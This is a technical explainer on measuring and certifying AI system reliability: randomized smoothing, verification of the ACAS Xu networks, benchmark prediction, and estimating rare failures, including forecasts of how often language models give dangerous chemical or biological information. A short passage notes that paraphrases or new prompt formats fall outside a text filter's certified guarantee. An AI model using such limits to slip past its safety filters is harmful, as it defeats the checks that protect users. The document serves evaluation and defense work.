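An evaluator who cannot show that a network is smooth can build a smooth classifier from it. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for normally distributed noise when nothing else is known about the network.

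Suppose each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker now shifts the image by a distance r. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The shift makes noisy images that lie far in its own direction more likely, and those that lie far in the opposite direction less likely. The "cat" share falls most if the network answers "cat" on exactly the images that lose the most probability. These are all the images on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
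2. For this boundary to give a share of p before the shift, it must lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.
3. After the shift, the boundary is closer by r, and the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The guaranteed radius is therefore

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

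With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16. An attacker who shifts the image by 1.0 can lower the "cat" share to 63% at worst, so the prediction is still "cat".

The formula is another case of the margin rule, because Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any underlying network. Here the constant is 2 and the margin above zero is 2.33, so dividing the margin by the constant gives the same 1.16.

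Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling and puts a lower confidence limit into the formula. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Even if all the copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ.

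The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still classify a peacock as a scorpion after a change to the image too small to see, so a company that certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original has no guarantee for the system it uses.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the noise hides detail. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

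| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

At a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37% with smoothing, well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached seven years later with a far larger network. The 37% comes from only 500 photographs, but its sampling error of about ±4 points is much smaller than the difference. However, smoothing needs 100,000 runs per image for a guarantee that is only probable, whereas the newer network gives a certain one in a single run.

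### Limits in high dimension and for text

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a series of negative results for randomized smoothing, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work on the method's "curse of dimensionality". Part of the difficulty is that the radius limits the total change to an image. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values equally, a radius of 1.16 lets each move by only 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a fixed radius, this allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension.

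Cohen and colleagues reply that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If each side of an image has four times as many pixels, a viewer can average blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts independent noise to a quarter. The developer can then use four times as much noise and get four times the radius. Spread evenly over 16 times as many values, that radius leaves the change allowed per value the same. This works because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. If the additional values carried independent information, averaging would destroy it and the change allowed per value would shrink.

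Text requires a different kind of noise, such as deleting words at random. Suppose a classifier decides by majority vote whether a 100-word message is harmful, and each vote is based on only ten words, chosen at random. An attacker who replaces one word can affect only the 10% of votes that include that word. Replacing two words can affect 19% of the votes, and replacing three can affect 27%. If 70% of the votes were originally for "harmful", at least 51% still are after two replacements, so the decision stands, but three replacements could change it.

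The classifier has to judge the message from a tenth of its words, which will often be too few. The guarantee also covers only a couple of replaced words, whereas a paraphrase or a new prompt format changes many tokens. Smoothing needs a vote between fixed answers. It can apply to a filter that labels messages harmful or harmless, but two long chatbot answers are rarely identical, so there is usually no majority to count.

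## Why does the number of input dimensions defeat some bounds and not others?

A smoothness bound extends a test result to nearby inputs. To make a claim about every possible input, an evaluator needs enough tests that every input is near at least one of them, and the number of tests required can grow extremely fast with the number of input dimensions.

### Covering the whole space

Suppose a system has d numerical inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a unit cube. The distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate. The system's performance has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this distance, and the evaluator wants to predict it everywhere to within 0.1.

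1. A test result is accurate to within 0.1 for every input at a distance of up to 0.1. These inputs form a small cube with sides of 0.2.
2. Five small cubes fit along each edge of the unit cube, with tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A full grid of 5ᵈ tests therefore covers the space.
3. No other arrangement needs fewer tests. Each small cube has a volume of 0.2ᵈ, so fewer than 5ᵈ of them cannot fill a volume of 1.

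This minimum, the covering number, is 25 for two inputs, 3,125 for five and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for a hundred. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

A better prediction method would not help. Suppose every test gives a result of 0.5, and some input is more than 0.1 away from all the tests. Performance might rise with the distance from the nearest test, or it might fall at the same rate. Both possibilities fit the results, but they differ by more than 0.2 at that input, so no prediction can be within 0.1 of both. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call a function like this, which has the same value at every test but changes between them, a fooling function.

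Covering the hundred-dimensional cube in this example would take even more tests with ordinary Euclidean distance, at least 4 × 10¹³⁹. Keeping the original distance and halving the Lipschitz constant to 0.5 would still leave 3¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At a constant of 0.2, a single test in the centre is enough, but only because performance then varies by at most 0.2 over the whole cube.

### What smoothness and randomness can buy

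Turning the count around, n well-placed tests give an error of about 0.5 · n^(−1/d). Functions with more bounded derivatives allow a faster rate. If the analyst divides the cube into n small cubes, each has a width of n^(−1/d). A polynomial fitted within a small cube leaves an error proportional to the width raised to the power s, where s is the number of bounded derivatives. The error therefore falls as

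n^(−s/d).

Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, credits Bakhvalov (1959) with proving that no fixed set of test points can improve on this rate for all such functions, even if the analyst only wants the function's average. However, the error of an average over random tests falls as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. The table shows how many times more tests each approach needs to make its error ten times smaller.

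| Number of inputs | Fixed points, one derivative | Fixed points, four derivatives | Average of random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 18 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 320 | 100 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁵ | 100 |

Owen explains why the last column does not contradict Bakhvalov's theorem. In the theorem, an adversary sees the test points and then chooses the worst function for them, whereas in Monte Carlo sampling the function is fixed before the analyst draws the points at random. An evaluator gets the same protection by drawing questions after the developer has finished the system. With a published benchmark, the order is often reversed because developers can see the questions first.

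Predicting a function accurately at every input can take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, d, even when the tests are chosen at random. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of functions that have infinitely many derivatives, all bounded by 1. Predicting these everywhere with an error below 1 takes at least 2^(d/2) tests when d is even, or about 10¹⁵ when d = 100. The proof uses a family of these functions with 2^(d/2) adjustable coefficients. Each test imposes one equation on the coefficients, so with fewer tests than coefficients, some function in the family is zero at every test and reaches 1 somewhere else. Kunsch's dissertation, *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017), shows that the growth remains exponential with random tests.

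The typical error over all inputs is sometimes easier to bound than the largest error. For one class of functions in Krieg and Ullrich, the number of random tests needed for an error of 0.1 grows only as about d^2.3, where d is the number of input dimensions.

Low dimension can also make estimates of averages more accurate. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the test points more evenly than random sampling does, and the randomized version that Owen recommends still gives a standard error. He tried it on five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs, using 10,240 evaluations of each. The variance was 3.4 times smaller than with ordinary random points for a robot arm, and about 2 million times smaller for an electronic circuit. The method works best when the output depends mainly on single inputs and on interactions between a few of them. An evaluator could use it for tasks that a program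 generates from numerical settings, such as mazes of different sizes, but not for ordinary exam questions, which have no coordinates along which to spread them.

### Does evaluation need exponentially many samples?

Burden (2024) states in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the number of samples must rise exponentially with the number of task dimensions "to attain a fixed level of evaluation coverage". Coverage here means how densely the tests fill the space of tasks, not how often a confidence interval contains the true value. One of his examples is a maze, which can vary in width, height, wall layout and goal position.

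The statement is correct about coverage, as the count of small cubes shows, but it would be wrong about an average. At a success rate of 80%, an evaluator needs about 1,540 random mazes for a 95% interval of ±2 points, whether each maze has two parameters or two hundred. Burden does not apply the statement to averages, but a reader could easily take it as a reason to distrust every score from a modest sample.

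Burden wants coverage because he thinks evaluation should predict how a system will behave in use. He imagines a chess program that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur. Its average result against a random mix of opponents could be excellent, but would be little help in predicting its result against the next amateur. Supporting a claim about each individual task therefore does require a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, unless the evaluator knows something more about the system.

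Many useful claims are more specific than an overall average but less specific than a prediction for every task. Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 tasks at random and labels each with ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it involves arithmetic. If the features are independent and each appears in half the tasks, about 1,000 tasks have any given feature, and the average over those tasks has a standard error of 1.3 points at a success rate of 80%. About 500 tasks have any given pair of features, which raises the standard error to 1.8 points. But the ten features make 1,024 full combinations, with about two tasks in each. The evaluator can therefore check every feature and every pair, with a correction for the number of comparisons, but has almost no evidence about most full combinations.

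### Polynomial chaos

Engineers face the same problem when each run of a simulation takes hours. They often run it a limited number of times and fit a surrogate, a cheap formula that approximates the simulation. Polynomial chaos is a surrogate made of polynomials chosen to suit the distribution of the inputs. The name has nothing to do with chaotic systems. Under that distribution, the polynomials Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and so on each have mean 0 and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with one another. The analyst fits the coefficients in

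y ≈ c₀ + c₁Ψ₁ + c₂Ψ₂ + …

The mean of the output is then c₀, and its variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs and the fit is y = 3 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The first input alone accounts for 80% of the variance, and its interaction with the second accounts for the rest. Once the analyst has the coefficients, propagating the input uncertainty requires no more simulation runs.

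A polynomial of degree p in d inputs has (d + p)!/(d! · p!) terms. A cubic has 20 terms for 3 inputs, 286 for 10 and 176,851 for 100. An ordinary fit needs at least one run per term, so with 100 inputs and an hour per run, a single computer would take at least 20 years. This is still far fewer runs than the 8 × 10⁶⁹ tests needed to cover the space, because the number of terms in a cubic grows only as the cube of d. But the fit assumes that a cubic describes the response well, which is a much stronger assumption than assuming a Lipschitz constant.

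The method therefore suits simulations with few uncertain inputs and a response that changes smoothly, such as the sag of a beam as its load and stiffness vary. It works badly when the response jumps. Suppose tasks have an easiness x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a system solves every task above zero and none below. The best-fitting cubic for its success rate is 0.5 + 1.41x − 1.09x³. The cubic's average is exactly right, at 50%, but it predicts a success rate of 111% at an easiness of 0.65 and 51% at 0.01, when the system always succeeds at both.

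For a smooth response, an analyst can check the fit by raising the degree and adding runs to see whether the error shrinks at the expected rate. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, list polynomial chaos among the few kinds of surrogate with enough theory for this check. They explain why it is harder when the surrogate is a neural network:

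- Outside special cases, nobody knows the rate at which the error should fall.
- No standard procedure tells the analyst how much wider or deeper to make the network as the data increase.
- The error often stops falling because training gets stuck in an imperfect solution. A polynomial fit has no such optimization error, apart from rounding.

These problems also undermine Richardson extrapolation, because the difference between two trained networks depends partly on the training sample and the random starting weights. Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining with different samples and random seeds, and reporting how much the error varies. They still recommend reporting how the error changes with more data, even without a theoretical rate to compare it with. Such a test can show that a surrogate has stopped improving, but it does not bound the error on an input far from the data.

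### A network with five inputs

Much stronger claims are possible when a network has few inputs. In a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, developers replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns in either direction, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

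Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad instruction somewhere between the tested cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead proved statements about whole regions of inputs. Their algorithm looks for a counterexample:

1. The analyst writes the network as linear equations plus one condition for each ReLU unit, and adds inequalities that describe a violation, such as an aircraft directly ahead combined with the instruction "clear of conflict".
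2. The algorithm searches for values that satisfy everything, repairing broken conditions as it goes.
3. If it has to repair the same unit repeatedly, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is on and one where it is off.
4. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists anywhere in the region.

Katz and colleagues proved on 42 networks that an aircraft directly ahead never leads to "clear of conflict" within the regions they specified. They also proved a property about distant and slower aircraft for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours in total. The other four runs hit the time limit. For one network, the algorithm found an input where the instruction was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy.

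The algorithm benefits from having few inputs, even though it needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid of tests. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, or 50 per layer on average. In principle, 50 units in the first layer could be on or off in 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. But 50 flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million regions, so nearly all of those combinations are impossible. Later layers split these regions further, which helps explain why some proofs took days.

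Verification software has since improved. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) included 186 ACAS Xu problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the competition allowed only 116 seconds per problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe tools that also handle image classifiers and transformers. A typical image problem covers only a small neighbourhood of one picture. For larger networks and inputs, one team used a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

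Even a proof over five input dimensions has limits. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that their proofs are therefore not fully guaranteed. The proofs cover the instructions, but not whether aircraft that follow them avoid each other. An analyst also has to write the requirement as inequalities between numbers. This is possible for "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is directly ahead", but nobody has a comparable formula for a correct legal summary.

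### Hidden low dimension

A system with thousands of inputs may behave as if it had only a few. Krieg and Ullrich conclude that in high dimensions, assuming some hidden structure of this kind usually helps more than assuming more derivatives. An evaluator who relies on such structure has to check that it exists.

The inputs may lie near a low-dimensional surface. Suppose a fixed camera photographs an object on a turntable under an adjustable lamp. Each picture may have 150,528 brightness values, but the turntable's angle and the lamp's strength determine all of them. If performance varies smoothly with these two settings, a few dozen tests may be enough.

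When the settings are unknown, an analyst can estimate their number, the intrinsic dimension, by counting neighbours. On a surface of dimension k, doubling the radius around a typical data point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵏ, so if the count rises from 10 to 80, k is about 3. The estimate tends to be too low when k is large. With k = 40, the count should rise by a factor of about a trillion, which no dataset is large enough to show. Even a correct estimate of 40 would not help, because a surface with 40 dimensions would still require 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, tests. The estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the dataset. The tiny alteration that changed a picture's label from peacock to scorpion may move the picture off the surface of ordinary photographs.

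The inputs may instead fill the whole space while the output responds to only a few combinations of them. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) studies functions of this type. Engineers call the directions that matter an active subspace, and find them in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the output, the list of its slopes with respect to each input, at many random inputs.
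2. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average these matrices.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the output changes most.

For independent standard normal inputs and a function without jumps, the mean squared error from ignoring some directions is at most the sum of those directions' eigenvalues. If two of a hundred eigenvalues are large and the other 98 add up to 0.01, ignoring those 98 directions gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. A cubic in the two remaining directions has 10 terms, compared with 176,851 for a cubic in all 100. The eigenvalues are estimated from a sample of gradients, so the analyst could miss an input that matters only in a rare situation. The bound also limits the average error rather than the largest.

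The method fails when answers are marked right or wrong. Such a mark has a slope of zero except where it jumps, so all the eigenvalues are zero even if the system fails half the time. An evaluator could use the probability of the correct answer instead, but only for inputs that vary continuously.

### Predicting a score from a hundred questions

Item-response models are used to find hidden structure in the table of marks, which has one row per system and one column per question. The mixed model described earlier predicts each mark from one number for the system's ability and one for the question's difficulty. If the difficulties have already been estimated from older systems' marks, a new system needs to answer only enough questions to estimate its ability. The model then predicts the system's marks on the rest. This resembles the evaluation that Burden favours, which would report the largest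 maze a system can reliably solve rather than its success rate on a particular set of mazes.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) uses item-response models with several abilities per system. It estimates scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected ones, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. Most of this 140-fold reduction in questions comes from ordinary sampling. At an accuracy of 80%, a random sample of about 255 questions also has an average error of 2 points, so the model reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of only about 2.5.

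The accuracy of a short test depends on the new system resembling the old ones. Suppose half of a benchmark tests knowledge and half tests reasoning, and every older system was equally good at both. The short test has 80 knowledge questions and 20 reasoning questions, because the knowledge questions separated the older systems better. A new system gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and 90% of the reasoning questions, so its true score is 80%. On the short test it averages 74%, and a statistical model that assigns each system a single ability gives no basis for predicting a much higher score on the full benchmark. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not remove the error.

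Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested this weakness in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) by comparing 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods worked best for systems similar to those used to fit them. When the new systems were more accurate than any of the older ones, as a leading developer's new system would be, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average of a random sample.

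Evaluators usually check a prediction method by hiding some known results and trying to predict them. The National Research Council recommends such holdout tests for simulations, but warns that how to judge how far a test extrapolates is still an open question. Hiding randomly chosen systems mostly tests predictions for systems similar to those with known results. Hiding the newest or most accurate systems is a harder and more relevant test, though the next system may still differ in a new way.

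An evaluator who samples questions at random can use the model more safely by applying prediction-powered inference. The model's predictions take the place of the grader's marks, and the actual marks take the place of the human labels. As long as the predictions don't use the sampled marks, the estimate is unbiased, even for a system unlike any earlier one. If the predictions account for a third of the variance in the marks, the standard error from 100 questions falls from 4.0 points to 3.3.

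## What can a test say about failures too rare to appear in it?

If a system gives a harmful answer once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 questions will almost certainly produce none. The usual formula then gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. An evaluator can still work out how high the rate might be.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

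e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln 20/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate may therefore be as high as 0.03%. Over 100 million uses, that would be 30,000 failures.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and a system needs a true rate well below that to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one in two million, it passes only 22% of the time, rising to 74% at one in ten million.

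The bound holds only if the trials are independent and random and the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 10,000 trials are 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and failures depend mainly on the task, the evaluator can conclude only that the system fails on at most about 3% of tasks.

Road vehicles pose the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. If the target is one death per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 300 million miles without a death. The relative standard error of a count of k events is about 1/√k, so measuring that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 9.6 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of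 billions, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that test driving adds to existing confidence, because nobody develops a vehicle without taking abundant precautions. How much it adds depends on how confident the evaluator already was. Suppose a system fails either once in 10 million uses or once in 10,000. After 10,000 uses without a failure, an evaluator who was 90% sure of the lower rate becomes 96% sure, while one who was 50% sure becomes only 73% sure. Even so, according to the message, strong claims remain hard to prove.

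### Importance sampling

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can use importance sampling, which means testing there more often and correcting for it afterwards. The evaluator weights each failure by the probability of drawing that input in normal use divided by the probability of drawing it in the test. On average, the weighted share of failures equals the true failure rate.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 mixes two languages, and a system fails on 1% of those prompts and never on others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, and a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts would probably contain no failures. An evaluator could instead test 5,000 mixed-language prompts and 5,000 others. Mixed-language prompts would then make up half the test instead of a thousandth, so each failure on them gets a weight of 0.002. With 50 failures, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000,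 with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million prompts for the same precision.

Now suppose the system also fails on 10% of prompts that contain a long table, and that these make up another one in 1,000 prompts. The true failure rate is then 11 in 100,000. Only about five of the 5,000 other prompts contain long tables, and there is a 61% chance that none of them produces a failure. In that case, the evaluator reports a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.3, although the true rate is 11 times the estimate. In the remaining 39% of tests, at least one such failure appears, and because each has a weight of about 2, the estimate rises to 21 in 100,000 or more. The method is right on average, but most of the time it gives a low estimate with a narrow interval.

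An evaluator can guard against this by applying the rule of three to only the 5,000 prompts outside the suspected group. If none of them produces a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 60 in 100,000. That is twice the bound from 10,000 ordinary prompts without a failure, because only half the prompts in this test were outside the suspected group.

### Multilevel splitting

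When nobody knows where the failures are, an algorithm can approach them in stages. Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, needs a score s that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, with failure at s ≥ 0. The analyst sets rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · …

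If there are six stages and a tenth of the inputs at each stage pass, the failure probability is one in a million, but no stage requires observing an event rarer than one in ten.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to image classifiers. They add random noise to one image and estimate how often the classifier changes its answer. The score is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The algorithm works as follows:

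1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the copies exceed it, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors to get back to 10,000, then move each one by up to 2,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. This makes the duplicates differ from one another.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

One test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already used exact methods to show that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion ordinary random samples found none for 8 of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling. On image classifiers, the largest with about 2 million parameters, splitting's estimates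 agreed with ordinary sampling wherever failures were common enough for ordinary sampling to work. For rarer failures, there was nothing to compare the estimates with.

The method needs no Lipschitz constant. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the method handles many dimensions better than importance sampling with an explicit formula for the new distribution, and cites its use on autonomous-driving software. But the estimate is guaranteed to be right on average only if s varies continuously and the random steps produce a perfect sample at every level. In practice, the number of steps is finite and the copies resemble one another. Suppose a classifier fails whenever a particular pattern of pixels appears, but its scores on similar patterns don't indicate that a failure is near. The algorithm then won't favor copies close to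 that pattern, and will probably miss the failures.

If the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment), the algorithm stops and reports zero. A reported zero means that the algorithm found no failure before stopping. It doesn't prove that the failure probability is below the cut-off, so Webb and colleagues call it a statistical estimate, whereas any failure the algorithm finds proves that failures exist. They also warn that the method may not suit situations with an effective adversary, who needs only one failing input, however rare it is under random noise.

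### Rare outputs of language models

Small steps are harder to define for language models because their inputs are discrete. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Each input is a string of tokens drawn independently from a known distribution, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token.

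The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. For each combination of model and distribution, about 4.3 billion random inputs were run to estimate the true probabilities, and up to 256 target outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were selected. Each estimation method then got about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The estimates of the true probabilities are rough at the lower end of the range, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

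Wu and Hilton tried two families of methods. The first searches for inputs that produce the target and applies importance sampling. One version raises the probability of each token according to its average effect on the target's score, and treats token positions as independent. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

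The second family, activation extrapolation, works without finding a single input that produces the target. A transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. The better version records these activations for about 65,000 random inputs and splits each list into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial lists, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent. A simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

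The table converts the root-mean-square error in the log probability into a factor, so 10 means estimates are typically ten times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Search, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

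Searching worked better than extrapolation, and the random walk did best in the larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. But even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of about five on the four-layer model. These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. An evaluator facing a truly rare failure would not have those probabilities.

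The recombination method improved with many more samples, but only up to a point, and it remained worse than searching. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption was poor, but they still see a need for methods that don't search. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. No search will find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives its probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

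The experiments cover only single tokens at temperature zero. A developer could easily block a single dangerous token, but the failures that worry developers usually unfold over long answers or many actions.

### Estimating without running the network

ARC has since tried to calculate output probabilities from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing the structure could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An analyst who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. ARC estimates that this would take roughly 3 million samples, compared with 10¹⁸ for ordinary sampling.

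This gain depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three at once. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, but each condition becomes only 0.1% more common. An analyst could not detect the difference with a few million samples, and so has to establish independence from the structure of the network and its inputs.

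ARC's general claim, the "matching sampling principle", is that every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure, and that an algorithm can use this explanation to estimate the network's average output by deduction, as accurately as random sampling and in about the same time. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a conjecture. ARC has not formally defined which algorithms count as deductive. It hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

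The main result so far is a method that Wu and colleagues published in 2026, which tracks the shape of the distribution from layer to layer. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it outperforms sampling by even more for rare events than for averages. With the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1,100N samples for a standard error of that size.

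The method still works only on wide networks with random weights. ARC expects that extending it to trained networks will require information, collected during training, about which other features of the distribution to track. The method also often takes longer than sampling in practice, because ARC hasn't optimised it for real hardware. ARC has launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve its algorithms for random networks.

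### Forecasting from the highest risks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic test a different approach on full-size language models. They start from the fact that a test with no failures still contains information about risk, because each query has its own probability q of producing the unwanted behaviour, even when no sampled answer shows it. If the highest q rises from one in ten million among 100 queries to one in 3,000 among 1,000 queries, an even larger set will probably contain a riskier query.

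The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure q for every test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer or by sampling many answers. Convert it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln q).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters. For a million queries, this is the score that one query in a million exceeds.

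A straight line in these units means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves.

| Number of queries | −ln q for the riskiest query | q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

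The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent random values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. They support this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. The other two types would give different forecasts from the same ten scores.

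They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For the chance of at least one failure, they resampled the queries to simulate up to 500,000 uses. The table gives the method's average error as a factor, alongside that of a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

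| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q among the new queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with q above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

Forecasts of the highest q were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this covers the same forecasts as the average error of 47, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these errors involved very small probabilities, so they were small in absolute terms. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the method's tendency to overestimate grows with the length of the forecast.

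In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed answer. The average error in the highest q was only a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases. Part of the improvement comes from the measurement itself, because 500 answers are too few to measure a probability far below 0.2%, which makes very large error factors less likely.

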